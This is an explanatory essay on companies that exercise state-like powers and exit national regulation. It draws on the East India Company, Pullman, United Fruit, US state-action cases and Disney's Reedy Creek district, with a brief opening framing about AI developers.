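# Companies with state-like functions and their exit from national regulation

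## What does it mean for a company to act like a state or to exit regulation?

Private companies have at times governed territory, made rules for millions of people or run systems that governments could not easily do without. The East India Company, a trading firm, came to rule much of India. Mining companies have owned whole towns, and today a few American technology firms run the computers behind other countries' public services. Many such companies have also tried to escape regulation by fighting it, leaving or threatening to leave, or asking for a zone with its own laws. The developers of the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, again raise the questions of how much of a state's work a company can take on and whether any state can still hold it to account.

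### State functions and recognised authority

There is no agreed list of what a state does, but a workable one has six functions: making binding rules, judging disputes, levying taxes, using force, conducting diplomacy and supplying infrastructure that people cannot do without. Infrastructure is the most recent addition. In *Hybrid Sovereignty in World Politics*, Srivastava (2022) points out that Thomas Hobbes, writing in the seventeenth century, did not count rubbish collection among the marks of a sovereign. Many people now regard sanitation, schooling and public health as core duties of government. A company that lays water pipes today may therefore be doing the state's work, though it would not obviously have been doing so in 1650.

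Companies routinely perform several of these functions without being mistaken for governments. An online marketplace writes rules for its sellers, decides their disputes with buyers and takes a cut of each sale. But the sellers can leave, a court can overturn the marketplace's decisions, and other states would not accept its diplomats. A company can therefore perform a state's functions without holding an authority that others recognise. A government in exile, by contrast, may keep its recognition while controlling nothing. Even the people most eager to found private countries seem to accept this distinction. *Oligarchic sovereignty* (Atal, Taggart and colleagues, 2025) notes that the entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan, who coined the term "network state" for a new polity built by technologists, made diplomatic recognition by existing states part of its definition.

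The American security firm Blackwater exercised considerable power in Iraq on authority from the US government. In 2007 there were roughly 190,000 contractors in Iraq alongside 160,000 soldiers, and Blackwater held the State Department's largest contract there for protecting diplomats. On 16 September its guards killed seventeen Iraqi civilians in Nisour Square, Baghdad. An Iraqi witness at one of the later trials compared the firm's power to Saddam Hussein's and said it came from the United States. It was less clear who was responsible for the contractors' actions. Srivastava recounts how a drunken Blackwater contractor shot dead a guard of the Iraqi vice president on Christmas Eve 2006. The man lost his job, received a $2,000 fine and went home without facing charges, whereas a soldier would have faced a court martial.

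Srivastava's theory of "hybrid sovereignty" starts from this kind of mismatch. In what she calls Idealized Sovereignty, authority is public, supreme and indivisible, so each territory has one sovereign, which must be a state. In Lived Sovereignty, governments and private bodies share the work of governing. She argues that both are real and exist at once. Contractors such as Blackwater let the United States do things in Iraq that it could not have done with its army alone, so they did not simply take power away from the American state. Yet legal accountability still depended on identifying a single responsible public authority, and none was found.

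She distinguishes three types of sharing by how formal and how public the arrangement is. Contractual hybridity is the most open, as when a government hires a firm to run a prison, but it spreads accountability so widely that nobody is fully accountable. Institutional hybridity works through networks. Corporate lawyers and lobbyists, for instance, gain informal access to negotiations over trade rules, while people outside the network do not. In shadow hybridity, the exchange is hidden. Credit rating agencies rely on confidential information from the governments whose bonds they grade, and may soften a downgrade to keep that access, which somewhat reduces public trust in the grades. A single company can pass through all three types, as the East India Company did between 1678 and 1780.

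Srivastava declines to specify necessary and sufficient conditions for sovereign power, and her cases range from the East India Company to Amnesty International, the human rights organisation. Her scheme is therefore too broad to determine how state-like a particular company is, so one still has to ask which functions the company performs and who recognises its right to perform them.

In *Corporate Quasi-Sovereignty*, Chung objects instead that theories of this kind anchor authority in the state, whereas some technology firms now exercise "sovereign-like authority" that no state delegated to them. One of Chung's examples is Meta's decision to remove news from Facebook in Australia during a dispute over legislation, which Chung likens to a sovereign's veto. That comparison seems too strong, because although withdrawing a service can cause a government real trouble, no court or foreign state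 has to treat the withdrawal as law. But Chung is right about delegation, since no state commissioned Meta the way the State Department commissioned Blackwater.

In her *Interview* with E-International Relations, Srivastava expects governments to keep regulating AI companies while also governing through them, by relying on them for data analysis and storage.

### Which states may regulate a company

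Jurisdiction is a state's legal authority to regulate. Kamminga (2020), in *Extraterritoriality*, distinguishes the authority to make rules (prescriptive jurisdiction), decide disputes (adjudicative jurisdiction) and compel obedience (enforcement jurisdiction). The distinction matters because the limits on each differ greatly beyond a state's borders. The leading case is still a 1927 judgment of the Permanent Court of International Justice about a collision on the high seas between the French ship *Lotus* and a Turkish vessel. The court held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless a rule of international law permits it. States have more freedom to make rules about conduct abroad. The court's wording came close to allowing any such rule that international law does not forbid, but Kamminga concludes from state practice that a state needs a sufficient connection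 with the conduct.

A state can base its authority over companies on three main kinds of connection. It may regulate what happens on its territory. It may regulate its nationals, including companies, wherever they are. It may also claim authority over foreign conduct that has substantial effects at home, a principle that an American federal court stated in 1945 in a case against an aluminium company. European governments and the European Union have since relied on this principle in competition cases against Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google. The exact content of the principle remains unsettled, and Kamminga observes that states tend to pick whichever ground suits the policy they already favour.

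A translation service might have its legal seat in Canada, its servers in Iceland and its paying users in Brazil. Iceland can regulate the data centre because it is on Icelandic soil. Canada can regulate the company's conduct anywhere because the company is Canadian. If the service leaks the medical letters of Brazilian patients, Brazil can apply its privacy law because the harm occurred there. If Brazil then fines the company, Brazilian officials cannot search the office in Toronto or unplug the servers in Reykjavik. They can freeze any bank account the company has in São Paulo or ask Canada for help. In the usual terms, Canada is the company's home state, and Iceland and Brazil are host states.

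Some lawyers think Brazil's kind of claim has gone too far. In *Extraterritoriality's Empire*, Criddle (2024) argues that a state violates other peoples' right to self-determination when it imposes rules inside their countries that they have not accepted. He applies this argument to European rules on how Silicon Valley companies trade online and deploy AI. He does not object to a state regulating its own nationals abroad, provided they keep their full political rights. The home state's claim is therefore the hardest cross-border claim for a company to dispute.

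### Four forms of exit

A company that wants to get out from under a state's rules can do so in several ways, and each cuts a different tie.

The translation service might stop serving Brazil and change nothing else, which is called market withdrawal. This ends the company's dealings with Brazilian users but not its liability for past leaks. Canadian and Icelandic law still apply to the company as before.

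Relocation means moving staff, assets and operations. If the company moves its servers from Iceland to Norway, power over them shifts from Iceland to Norway. Brazil's claim does not change, because it never depended on where the servers were.

The company might instead re-domicile, which means changing its legal seat, say from Canada to Singapore. Its employees may all stay where they are. Canada can no longer regulate it as a Canadian company, but keeps territorial authority over any office that stays in Toronto.

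In a carve-out, the state grants a special legal regime to a company or to a zone inside the country, so the company does not have to move. In 2021 Steve Sisolak, then governor of Nevada, proposed one for technology companies. As Atal and colleagues describe the plan, a company that bought at least 78 square miles of land and invested $1 billion could have imposed its own taxes and set up its own courts and school districts. Sisolak soon backed down under criticism.

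A company practises regulatory arbitrage when it chooses a location or legal form because the rules there are lighter. "Exit" can mean escaping some regulation or all of it. A firm that moves its corporate seat but keeps its customers, for example, replaces one regulator and is still subject to the others.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman established exit as a concept in political theory in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with a firm or an organisation can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. He used loyalty to mean an attachment that makes them more likely to complain than to leave.

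Hirschman (1978), in *Exit, Voice, and the State*, extended the idea to governments and to capital. Some eighteenth-century writers had welcomed the mobility of money. Montesquieu thought that bills of exchange, which let merchants send wealth abroad without trace, forced rulers to govern more wisely. Adam Smith expected an owner of capital to abandon a country that taxed it too heavily. By the 1970s Hirschman also saw harm in this mobility, because capital often fled from governments that wanted to tax the rich or spread the gains of growth. The threat of exit therefore worked as a veto on reform. He thought the threat was much weaker against the largest and most powerful countries, because owners of capital there feel that they have nowhere else to go. He expected them to turn to voice instead, by trying to shape public opinion and policy.

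How much a threat to leave is worth depends on both sides. Clark, Golder and Golder (2017), in *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, worked this out as a small game, in which loyalty means simply putting up with a loss. A government takes something worth 1 from a citizen. The citizen can leave, for a payoff of E, put up with the loss, for a payoff of 0, or protest at a cost of c. If the citizen protests, the government either gives the benefit back or ignores the protest, and in the latter case the citizen chooses again between leaving and staying. The government values keeping the citizen at L. Reasoning backwards from the end, the government gives in only if two conditions hold:

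- E > 0, so that the citizen really would leave;
- L > 1, so that losing the citizen would cost the government more than it gained by the measure.

The citizen will protest only if a successful protest is worth at least as much to them as leaving (1 − c ≥ E).

The same arithmetic applies to a company facing a new rule. Suppose the rule costs it 1, lobbying costs 0.2, and moving away would leave it 0.3 better off than complying. If the government values its presence at 2, lobbying works and the company ends up 0.8 better off than if it had complied. If the government values its presence at 0.5, lobbying would fail, so the company leaves. If moving would instead leave it 0.4 worse off than complying, it stays and complies, however much the government values its presence.

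A credible exit is therefore necessary for influence in this model, but not sufficient. A company's behaviour is also a poor guide to its power. A company that leaves might have got its way by staying but found leaving more profitable, and a company that keeps quiet may be one the government knows it cannot do without. The game also assumes that all players know each other's payoffs. A real government has to guess what moving would cost a company, and the company has good reason to understate that cost.

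### Three kinds of business power

Political scientists classify business influence by its source. One type, instrumental power, comes from lobbying, donations and personal access to officials. *Are We All Amazon Primed?* (Culpepper and Thelen, 2019) reports that internet companies spent $50 million on US lobbying in 2017, a threefold increase since 2009.

Structural power comes from a government's dependence on private investment and jobs, and it works without lobbying. Politicians hold back from a measure because they expect firms to invest less or go elsewhere, a reaction that the political scientist Charles Lindblom called the "punishing recoil". In the terms of the game, the company has a high L and a believable E, and the government takes both into account before anyone protests. Structural power varies a good deal between countries and between firms. Google and Facebook employed relatively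 few people for their size, and Culpepper and Thelen trace much of the two companies' influence instead to users who would resent a politician for meddling with services they rely on every day.

Infrastructural power comes from running a system that others depend on and being able to restrict it or switch it off. (The sociologist Michael Mann used the term differently, for a state's capacity to carry out its decisions throughout society.) Alina Utrata's essay for the forum by Atal and colleagues gives the example of Starlink, the satellite internet network of Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Ukraine's forces relied on Starlink, and Utrata writes that Musk disabled access in 2022 to thwart a planned Ukrainian counteroffensive. Chung writes of Musk denying coverage, which could simply mean that he refused to extend it. The difference matters for judging Musk's conduct, but in both accounts he did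 not have to persuade any Ukrainian official. Utrata's essay swaps the labels "instrumental" and "structural" relative to Culpepper and Thelen's usage.

Cloud computing creates the same dependence on a larger scale. Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold 63% of the world market, and Indonesia has moved its entire immigration service onto Amazon's servers. But a company that runs vital systems can also become an instrument of its home state. In the same forum, Jack Taggart and Seth Schindler describe how rivalry with China has drawn American technology firms into their government's strategy. They write that the government gives subsidies and defence contracts to firms that cooperate, and that it publicly reprimanded Apple for moving production to India and Vietnam instead of the United States.

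## How did chartered companies come to govern, and how did states take the power back?

In 1600 Queen Elizabeth I granted a group of London merchants a royal charter that made them the East India Company and gave them the sole right to trade between England and Asia. The charter also let the Company wage war with the Crown's ships, punish offenders, and make laws that did not contradict England's. The British state took back the last of the Company's governing powers in 1858.

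### Why rulers gave powers away

Historians and political scientists call a chartered company that also governed, with its own laws, taxes, courts and armed forces, a company-state. Rulers created such companies mainly because they could not trade and govern at such distances themselves. *Company-states and the creation of the global international system* (Phillips and Sharman, 2020) points out that European monarchs around 1600 wanted the profits of long-distance trade but rarely had the money or the forces to pursue them. England had no permanent public debt until 1694. The voyage to Asia took about five months, so a minister in London could not closely supervise a governor in India. A charter cost the monarch very little, because the merchants put up the capital and took the risk in return for a monopoly on the trade.

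Other countries copied this form of company because it did better than the alternatives. Merchants had traditionally pooled their money for one voyage at a time, and a fall in the price of spices could ruin them. A company with permanent capital could wait for the price to recover. It could also keep its own soldiers and warships, so it did not have to pay others for protection and could attack its competitors.

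Companies were also somewhat better than states at controlling distant employees. The East India Company let its staff trade for themselves while working for it. The Hudson's Bay Company, which ran the fur trade in much of what is now Canada, searched supply ships and intercepted private letters. Portuguese crown officials in Asia, by contrast, served three-year terms, had no stake in the revenue, and often diverted as much of it as they could.

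A ruler who wanted to raise private money on a large scale apparently had to give up control over how the company spent it. The kings of France, Denmark and Portugal also founded companies but kept control of them, and investors stayed away. French kings promised shareholders a say in management and security for their capital, then broke both promises. Shares in the French companies became so unattractive that nobles could settle fines by buying them.

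### From trading posts to the government of Bengal

Srivastava's *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* (2022) describes how the Company acquired its powers in stages. From 1661 it could raise its own forces, choose their commanders and make peace with non-Christian rulers. In 1669 the Crown gave it Bombay, which Charles II had received from Portugal as part of a dowry, and the word "sovereignty" appeared in the Company's charters for the first time. From 1677 it could mint money.

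By then the Company was already behaving like a government. The historian Philip Stern argues in *The Company-State* (2011) that it was a political body long before it made any large conquests. Peers (2012) describes some of the evidence in a review of the book. In 1687 the Company gave Madras a mayor and twelve aldermen, on the model of Plymouth, and its officials there decided who could carry an umbrella. It executed people on the island of St Helena. By the late 1680s it was at war with both Siam and the nawab of Bengal, who governed the province under the Mughal emperor.

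In 1683–84 an English court had to decide where this authority came from. The Company had sued Thomas Sandys, an "interloper" who traded without its licence, after the Admiralty stopped his ship on the Thames. Sandys did not deny that he meant to sail east, but argued that the Company's charter granted a monopoly and was therefore void at common law. The Company replied that it, not the Crown, maintained the forts and conducted the diplomacy that made the trade possible. The defence answered that this made the Company a sort of republic.

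The Company won, but the court held that power over the trade, like power over war and peace, belonged to the king, so the Company held its authority from him. The judgment still ended with an idea from the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius, that the Company's long possession of the trade "will in time give a right." Some historians hold that the Court of King's Bench later reversed the ruling in *Nightingale v. Bridges*, a case about the Royal African Company, but *Parting Companies* challenges the view that the courts sided so firmly with the opponents of monopoly.

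In India, the Company had a second source of authority, the Mughal emperor, whose permission it needed to operate. The directors told their staff to take each *farman*, or imperial grant, in the name of the Company and not of the English nation. This let them argue that England's government had no jurisdiction over their settlements. The practice is close to regulatory arbitrage, except that the Company was choosing between two sovereigns without moving.

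These grants were expensive. In 1715 the Company sent an embassy to the emperor Farrukhsiyar with 160 wagons of presents and stores, and a clockmaker solely to look after the clocks among them. According to Stern, the envoys spent more each month at Delhi than the Company spent on its garrison in Calcutta. They nearly gave up before the emperor agreed in 1717. The directors rewarded their ambassador with £5,000.

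Ten years later Bengal's exports made up 70% of the Company's trade. In 1756 a new nawab, Siraj ud-Daulah, attacked the Company's fort at Calcutta. The Company's commander, Robert Clive, retook the city in January 1757 and defeated the nawab at Plassey in June. In 1765 the Company obtained from the Mughals the *diwani*, the right to collect Bengal's taxes. It now taxed about 10 million people, twice the population of England.

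### When delegated power became a right

Srivastava wanted to know whether the Company's leaders thought of themselves as sovereign. She worked from the records of all 16,740 meetings that its directors and shareholders held between 1678 and 1795. Software could not read the old handwriting, so she went through them herself. She skimmed the directors' minutes up to 1780, sometimes using the clerks' indexes, and read the full records of 600 special shareholder sessions, where any major charter change should have come up. Few people at the time used the word "sovereignty" consistently, so she also looked for claims about the Company's "rights".

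She finds that the directors at first treated their powers as a privilege on loan from Crown and Parliament, but after the conquest of Bengal treated them as the Company's own. They defended their "rights, privileges, and inheritances" when they petitioned against a rival company in 1698, but spoke only of rights when they petitioned against government oversight in 1772. Clive told Parliament in 1769 that the Company were sovereigns of a country larger than France and Spain together, and did not say that anyone had granted it to them.

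Srivastava calls the mechanism "war awakens sovereigns". It builds on the familiar thesis that war makes states, because rulers who need to pay for armies build up taxation and bureaucracy. She adds the effect of making peace. To end a war, each side has to say what it holds, on what legal basis, and who is entitled to sign. The Company's officers had to do this repeatedly. In the early 1750s they secretly negotiated with the French East India Company to divide territory and exchange prisoners. Later they bargained with the Dutch company over who should be nawab of Bengal. After years of defending such claims against outsiders, the directors came to believe them.

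By 1769 the Crown had to ask the East India Company to give the commander of a royal ship a vote on the Company's governing councils in India. The directors let him take part in decisions on war and peace only when the king's forces were involved.

Srivastava also counted how often the directors discussed the Company's sovereign rights in each year from 1750 to 1775. The count rose around peace agreements in 1753, 1761 and 1765, as her mechanism predicts. But it was highest in 1773, when Parliament was threatening the Company, so domestic regulation seems to have prompted such claims at least as strongly as peace agreements did. The minutes record decisions, not debates, and almost any corporation under attack will talk about its rights. In the 1770s the directors were still appealing to their charter and the law of the land.

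The arguments of Warren Hastings, who governed Bengal for the Company from the 1770s, give her better support. He argued that the Company's rights over the territory of Benares came from Mughal law and custom, not from any Act of Parliament. However one interprets the word count, he was claiming that the Company held power independently of Britain.

Stern's account makes the change look less sudden. In 1689 the directors had already written to Bombay that revenue "must make us a nation in India". Stern doesn't find this very odd, because towns, guilds and universities in early modern Europe also governed their members. Srivastava quotes the same letter and accepts that the Company wanted a state of its own early on, but dates its claim to hold power in its own right to the years after Plassey. Given the letter, it seems more likely that Bengal's taxes gave the directors the means to act on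 an ambition some of their predecessors had held for decades than that the ambition arose suddenly.

### How Parliament regained control

The Company's dependence on its home state was the government's oldest source of leverage over it. The Company could not protect its sea lanes from pirates and European rivals on its own, and each time it turned to the Admiralty for help it gave up some autonomy. Its monopoly also depended on the government's willingness to enforce it. Bogart's *The East Indian Monopoly and the Transition from Limited Access in England* describes how kings and parliaments let interlopers into the market and made the Company lend the government money to keep its privileges. In the late 1690s Parliament went further and created a rival company by statute. The two merged in 1709. This pressure raised money for the government but did little to reduce the Company's power in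 India.

The state gained power over the East India Company much faster by bailing it out. In 1767, when Parliament began to ask who owned the revenues of Bengal, the Company agreed to pay the government £400,000 a year to keep them. Within three years it could not pay, because corruption and wars had drained its funds and it was losing the American tea trade to Dutch smugglers. In 1772 the prime minister, Lord North, offered a bailout of £1.5 million in exchange for the right to appoint a governor-general in India. Parliament then resolved that the Company's territory and its "military and civil powers" belonged by right to the state.

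The directors answered that they would rather refuse the money. In Hirschman's terms, they had plenty of voice but hardly any exit, because the Company's charter and shareholders were in Britain. But North needed them too, because Indian wealth reached Britain mainly through the Company's monopoly, and the Company had many friends in Parliament. So North dropped the question of who owned Bengal, and the Act of 1773 made Hastings governor-general but left the monopoly in place. Parliament had gained its first real role in governing India within about three years of the crisis.

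Supervision took longer to have any effect, partly because it took ten months to send a letter to India and get a reply. In 1782 Parliament called on the directors to dismiss Hastings for unlawfully imprisoning the raja of Benares. They agreed in August but changed their minds in October, after he had gained ground in a war against the Marathas, a major Indian power. Pitt's India Act of 1784 therefore placed six government commissioners over the Company, gave ministers final authority and forbade wars of conquest. Hastings still interfered in a conflict in Delhi that year, and the directors largely let him decide which posts the Act required him to cut.

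Hastings came home in 1785, and the House of Commons impeached him. His trial in the House of Lords opened in 1788 and lasted seven years. Edmund Burke, who led the prosecution, argued that no legitimate government can delegate absolute power, so the Company had only ever been a subordinate sovereign. The Lords acquitted Hastings, as Burke had expected, because many of the Company's directors and shareholders sat among them. Srivastava sees the trial as a transition to a stricter idea of sovereignty, in which Parliament would no longer share supreme authority with a company.

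Eleven years after the 1784 Act, the Company could not settle a former employee's pension without the government's consent, which suggests that the commissioners by then had real power. The directors voted unanimously to pay Hastings's legal costs and give him a pension of £5,000 a year, but the commissioners allowed him £4,000 and refused to cover the costs.

Charter renewal was the most predictable way for Parliament to take power back, because an expiring charter gave it a date on which to set new terms, but it was slow. The Company lost its monopoly of trade with India in 1813, more than two centuries after Elizabeth's grant. At the next renewal, in 1833, Parliament ended the Company's trading altogether but left it governing India. Stern quotes the politician Thomas Babington Macaulay, who said that year that it was "very strange" for a company of traders to rule more people than the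 British government ruled directly.

The Indian rebellion of 1857 led to the end of the Company's rule. The British government took over the administration of India in 1858, ninety-three years after the Company began taxing Bengal, and the Company ceased to exist in 1874. No single measure had been enough to take back its powers. The bailout quickly gave Parliament a say but left most of those powers intact, and supervisors and charter renewals then reduced them over several decades.

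### Why company-states disappeared

The Dutch East India Company, founded in 1602, came to a quicker end. In the seventeenth century it had the strongest navy between East Africa and the Americas. By the late eighteenth century its governor in Batavia, now Jakarta, ruled more people than lived in the Netherlands. But for most of that century its territories cost more to run than its trade brought in, and by 1800 it was bankrupt. After the Napoleonic Wars the Dutch government ruled the same territories directly.

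Phillips and Sharman attribute both collapses to the same problem. A company could profit from ports and shipping routes, but after conquest it also had to pay for armies and officials to rule large populations, which used up the profits. Meanwhile, the home states had grown stronger. By the nineteenth century they could send salaried officials recruited by competitive examination, and their navies were suppressing the pirates that merchants had once needed their own warships to fight. Phillips and Sharman's *Outsourcing Empire* adds that people increasingly regarded government and business as separate, so a company that did both came to seem illegitimate.

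Srivastava argues that British politicians were reacting not only to misrule and debt but also to a company that claimed sovereignty for itself. The Dutch case suggests that a company could lose its powers without making such a claim, because running out of money was enough. The case of the Hudson's Bay Company also suggests that no such claim was needed. The company gave up its governing powers in 1870, after officials in London and Canada decided that it could not keep its lands out of American hands, and the British government bought it out. Srivastava's argument still helps explain why Parliament spent so much effort on the principle of who owned Bengal when it had few means of governing the province itself.

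European governments tried the model again in the late nineteenth century, when they wanted private investors to pay for new colonies. Some copied the old charters word for word. The German companies in Africa and New Guinea folded within a few years. The British South Africa Company, which Cecil Rhodes founded in 1889, governed what is now Zimbabwe. It lasted longer than the German companies but lost money. Phillips and Sharman conclude that company-states had become unviable, since none of the new ones had nearly the military or political power of the old.

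Stern has since put more weight on continuity. *Empire, Incorporated*, as Raianu (2025) describes it in a review, follows hundreds of companies that built and ran parts of the British Empire, with successors active into the late twentieth century. On this view, nobody ever settled whether a corporation extends a state's power, limits it or holds power of its own. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Phillips and Sharman are writing about companies that could fight wars and make treaties in their own right. Most such companies had gone by 1900, while others kept running railways, plantations and whole districts under governments that could overrule them.

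## What happens when a company runs a town or a concession?

A company that owns all the land in a place can govern it without a royal charter. Property law lets a landlord decide who may live in a house, what tenants may do there and who may walk along the street outside. If the landlord is also the main employer, the lease works much like a set of by-laws and the rent like a tax, which the company can deduct from wages. A worker who annoys a foreman may lose a job, a home and credit at the company shop in the same week. State officers still remove trespassers when the owner asks, but some states have handed part of their policing power to companies too. From the 1860s, Pennsylvania gave police powers to guards whom railway and mining companies chose and paid. A place run this way is an enclave, a bounded area where a company's rules replace part of the country's ordinary law.

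### Pullman, Illinois

Pullman's Palace Car Company made railway sleeping cars. Around 1880 it bought pasture beside Lake Calumet, about fourteen miles from its Chicago offices, and within two years it had built a factory and 2,200 dwellings there. About 12,000 people came to live in the town, all as tenants. The company owned the streets, the church, the theatre, the hotel, the school buildings and the gas and water works. It pumped the town's sewage onto a company farm, which grew celery for sale in Chicago.

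The company was never the only authority, since residents voted in ordinary local elections and Chicago annexed the area in 1889. Its power came from being both employer and landlord. In the depression that began in 1893, it cut wages by about a quarter but did not lower rents. A federal commission later found that its rents were 20 to 25% higher than those for similar homes nearby. The commission also reported that the company's annual wage bill had fallen from $7.2 million to $4.5 million while dividends rose from $2.5 million to $2.9 million.

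The workers walked out in May 1894. Members of the American Railway Union, led by Eugene Debs, then refused to handle trains with Pullman cars, and rail traffic stopped across much of the country. A federal court ordered the union to end the boycott, and President Grover Cleveland sent troops to Chicago against the wishes of the governor of Illinois. The strike collapsed in July, but the company had needed federal soldiers to defeat it.

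Illinois's attorney general, Maurice Moloney, asked the courts to revoke the company's charter because it had used powers the charter did not grant. The charter, a state law of 1867, let the company make and sell railway cars and hold the land necessary for its business. The company argued that housing was necessary because skilled men would not come to an empty site without homes, schools and shops. In October 1898 the Supreme Court of Illinois, in *People ex rel. Moloney v. Pullman's Palace-Car Co.*, rejected the argument, with three judges dissenting. The court reasoned that Chicago was a short train ride away, and that private builders and shopkeepers would have supplied the town if the company had left them room. It also objected on principle, calling a town that belonged entirely to a corporation "incompatible with the theory and spirit of our institutions". The state had known about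 the town for years and had taxed it, but the court decided this made no difference. The court let the company keep its Chicago office block and continue selling whisky on its trains.

The company sold the houses over roughly the next decade. But the ruling was narrow. The judges accepted that a mine or sawmill in remote country might have to house its workers, and workers in those places had the fewest alternatives. The ruling also depended on a charter that listed what the company could do, so the argument mostly stopped applying once states let companies form for any lawful purpose.

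### United Fruit in Costa Rica

In poorer countries, a foreign company often got its land through a concession, a contract with the national government. In 1884, Costa Rica had large debts to British lenders and an unfinished railway to the Caribbean. The American businessman Minor Keith agreed by contract to renegotiate the debt and finish the line. In return, he received a 99-year lease on the railway and 800,000 acres of tax-free land, about 6% of the country. Keith planted bananas beside the track, and in 1899 he merged his fruit business with a Boston firm to form the United Fruit Company.

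The company ran the railway, plantations, workers' housing and shops. It had to bring workers to remote places, so it also built sanitation, ran health programmes and treated sick employees (Marginal Revolution, *Politically Incorrect Paper of the Day*, 2019).

Comparing banana districts with the rest of Costa Rica can't easily show whether all this left people better off, since the company may simply have picked the best land. In *Multinationals, Monopsony, and Local Development*, Méndez and Van Patten (2022) instead used a geographic regression discontinuity design, comparing households just inside and just outside a boundary of the company's land whose position was unrelated to the outcomes they were measuring. Census data from 1973 to 2011 showed higher living standards on the company's side, and the advantage outlasted the company's departure in 1984. In an earlier version of the paper,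 they estimated that households in the former company areas were 29% less likely to be poor.

The economists found a likely reason in company documents, which show that managers worried constantly about attracting and keeping workers. The company therefore spent money on schools and hospitals, and spent more where workers could move away more easily. In a research brief for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Méndez-Chacón and Van Patten add that where workers cannot easily move, the effects of such a company can be negative both locally and for the whole country. In Hirschman's terms, workers' ability to exit restrained the company. The finding therefore gives little reason to expect similar benefits in enclaves where workers are in debt to the company or have nowhere else to go. A comparison of neighbours also cannot show what Costa Rica would have gained from a contract that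 taxed the company properly.

Costa Rica later won better terms from United Fruit, but it could not make the company stay. In 1954 President José Figueres got the company to double the share of its profits that it paid to the state, to about 30%, and to hand over its schools and hospitals. Bargaining with United Fruit was dangerous that year, when rebels backed by the US Central Intelligence Agency overthrew the president of Guatemala, whose government had expropriated the company's unused land. Twenty years later several banana-exporting countries, including Costa Rica, agreed to tax each box of bananas. United Fruit's successor, United Brands, paid a $1.25 million bribe in Honduras to get the tax there reduced. In 1984, after a long strike, the company closed its plantations on Costa Rica's Pacific coast.

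### When the Constitution applies on company property

The US Constitution's guarantees of free speech and fair procedure bind governments, but usually not private parties such as landlords or employers. Courts make an exception when they can treat a private body's conduct as the state's own. The rules for deciding this are called the state action doctrine.

The leading case, *Marsh v. Alabama* (1946), came from a company town. The Gulf Shipbuilding Corporation owned Chickasaw, Alabama, and paid the deputy sheriff who policed it. Grace Marsh, a Jehovah's Witness, was handing out religious literature on a pavement near the post office. The company had posted notices against soliciting without permission, and the deputy arrested her for trespass when she refused to leave. The Supreme Court overturned her conviction. Justice Hugo Black reasoned that owners who open their property to the public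 for their own advantage have to accept more limits on their rights over it. He also reasoned that the people of Chickasaw needed open channels of communication as much as people in any other town, regardless of who owned the property.

The Court extended this reasoning to a shopping centre in 1968 and abandoned the extension in 1976. Between those rulings, it decided *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison* (1974). An electricity company had cut off Catherine Jackson's supply in York, Pennsylvania, over unpaid bills, and she argued that the Constitution entitled her to notice and a hearing first. The company was state-licensed, heavily regulated and in effect her only supplier, but the Court ruled against her. It held that a private body performs a public function only if it exercises a power traditionally held only by the state, and supplying electricity had never been such a power. The Court also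 held that Pennsylvania was not responsible for the company's way of cutting people off, because the state had permitted it but not ordered it.

The Court applied the same test to speech in *Manhattan Community Access Corporation v. Halleck* (2019). New York City had chosen a private non-profit to run Manhattan's public-access television channels, and the non-profit suspended two producers after they made a film critical of it. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the First Amendment's free-speech protections did not bind the non-profit, because merely hosting other people's speech is not a traditional and exclusive function of government. Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, arguing that the city had a duty to provide the channels and had handed it to the non-profit. The majority left *Marsh* in place and counted running a company town among the very few functions that pass the test.

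This is why attempts to apply *Marsh* to online platforms have generally failed. In *Prager University v. Google* (2020), a conservative media group argued that YouTube had become a public forum and could not restrict the group's videos. A federal appeals court said that *Marsh* concerned a company that ran an entire town, whereas YouTube only hosts speech. The Supreme Court also indicated in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that a platform's choice of which posts to put in a feed can be protected expression.

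The argument for extending *Marsh* to large social media platforms starts from Black's reasoning, which relied heavily on the public's need for open channels of communication. The test of exclusive state functions came 28 years later. In 2017 the Court described social media as "the modern public square". People who leave a large platform also lose their audience, while Marsh could have walked to a nearby public highway. The argument is fairly strong on the reasoning of 1946 alone, but a platform bound by the First Amendment could not remove most lawful abuse or pornography, which many of its users want gone. Complaints like Jackson's, about losing a vital service without notice or a hearing, are easier to fix because a legislature can require notice and an appeal by ordinary statute.

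### Local governments that a company controls

A company can also work through a public body. Such a body is part of the state, so the Constitution binds it directly, but it can tax, zone and borrow in ways no landlord can.

Florida created the Reedy Creek Improvement District for Disney in 1967, covering about 25,000 acres around what became Walt Disney World. The district could levy taxes, issue bonds, write building codes and run roads, drainage and a fire service. The law also allowed it to build an airport or a nuclear power plant. Landowners elected its five supervisors with one vote per acre, so Disney in effect chose all of them. Weighting votes by land would be unlawful in an ordinary city, but in 1973 the Supreme Court allowed a California water district to do it because the district's purpose was narrow.

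Disney kept these powers for 55 years and then lost control of them within about ten months. In 2022 it publicly opposed a Florida law restricting lessons on sexual orientation and gender identity. Governor Ron DeSantis and the legislature responded with an act to dissolve the district. Dissolution could have left the neighbouring counties with about $1 billion of the district's debt, so in February 2023 the legislature kept the district, renamed it and let the governor appoint the board. Just before the takeover, the outgoing supervisors had signed long-term agreements that left Disney in control of development, but the new board declared them void. A federal judge dismissed Disney's claim of retaliation in January 2024, and the two sides settled that March. Under a new agreement in June, Disney promised to invest up to $17 billion and received fifteen years of certainty about what it could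 build. Disney could hardly have moved its parks, but Florida wanted the investment, so neither side had much to gain from continuing the fight.

Nevada's proposed "Innovation Zones" for technology companies would have covered more government functions than Reedy Creek did, including courts and schools. The idea came from Jeffrey Berns, whom Atal and colleagues describe as a cryptocurrency millionaire. His company, Blockchains, already owned a large tract east of Reno. Under the draft bill, the governor would have appointed the first members of a board with the powers of a county government. In April 2021 Governor Sisolak asked legislators to study the plan instead of passing it, and Blockchains abandoned it that autumn, so the board was never created.

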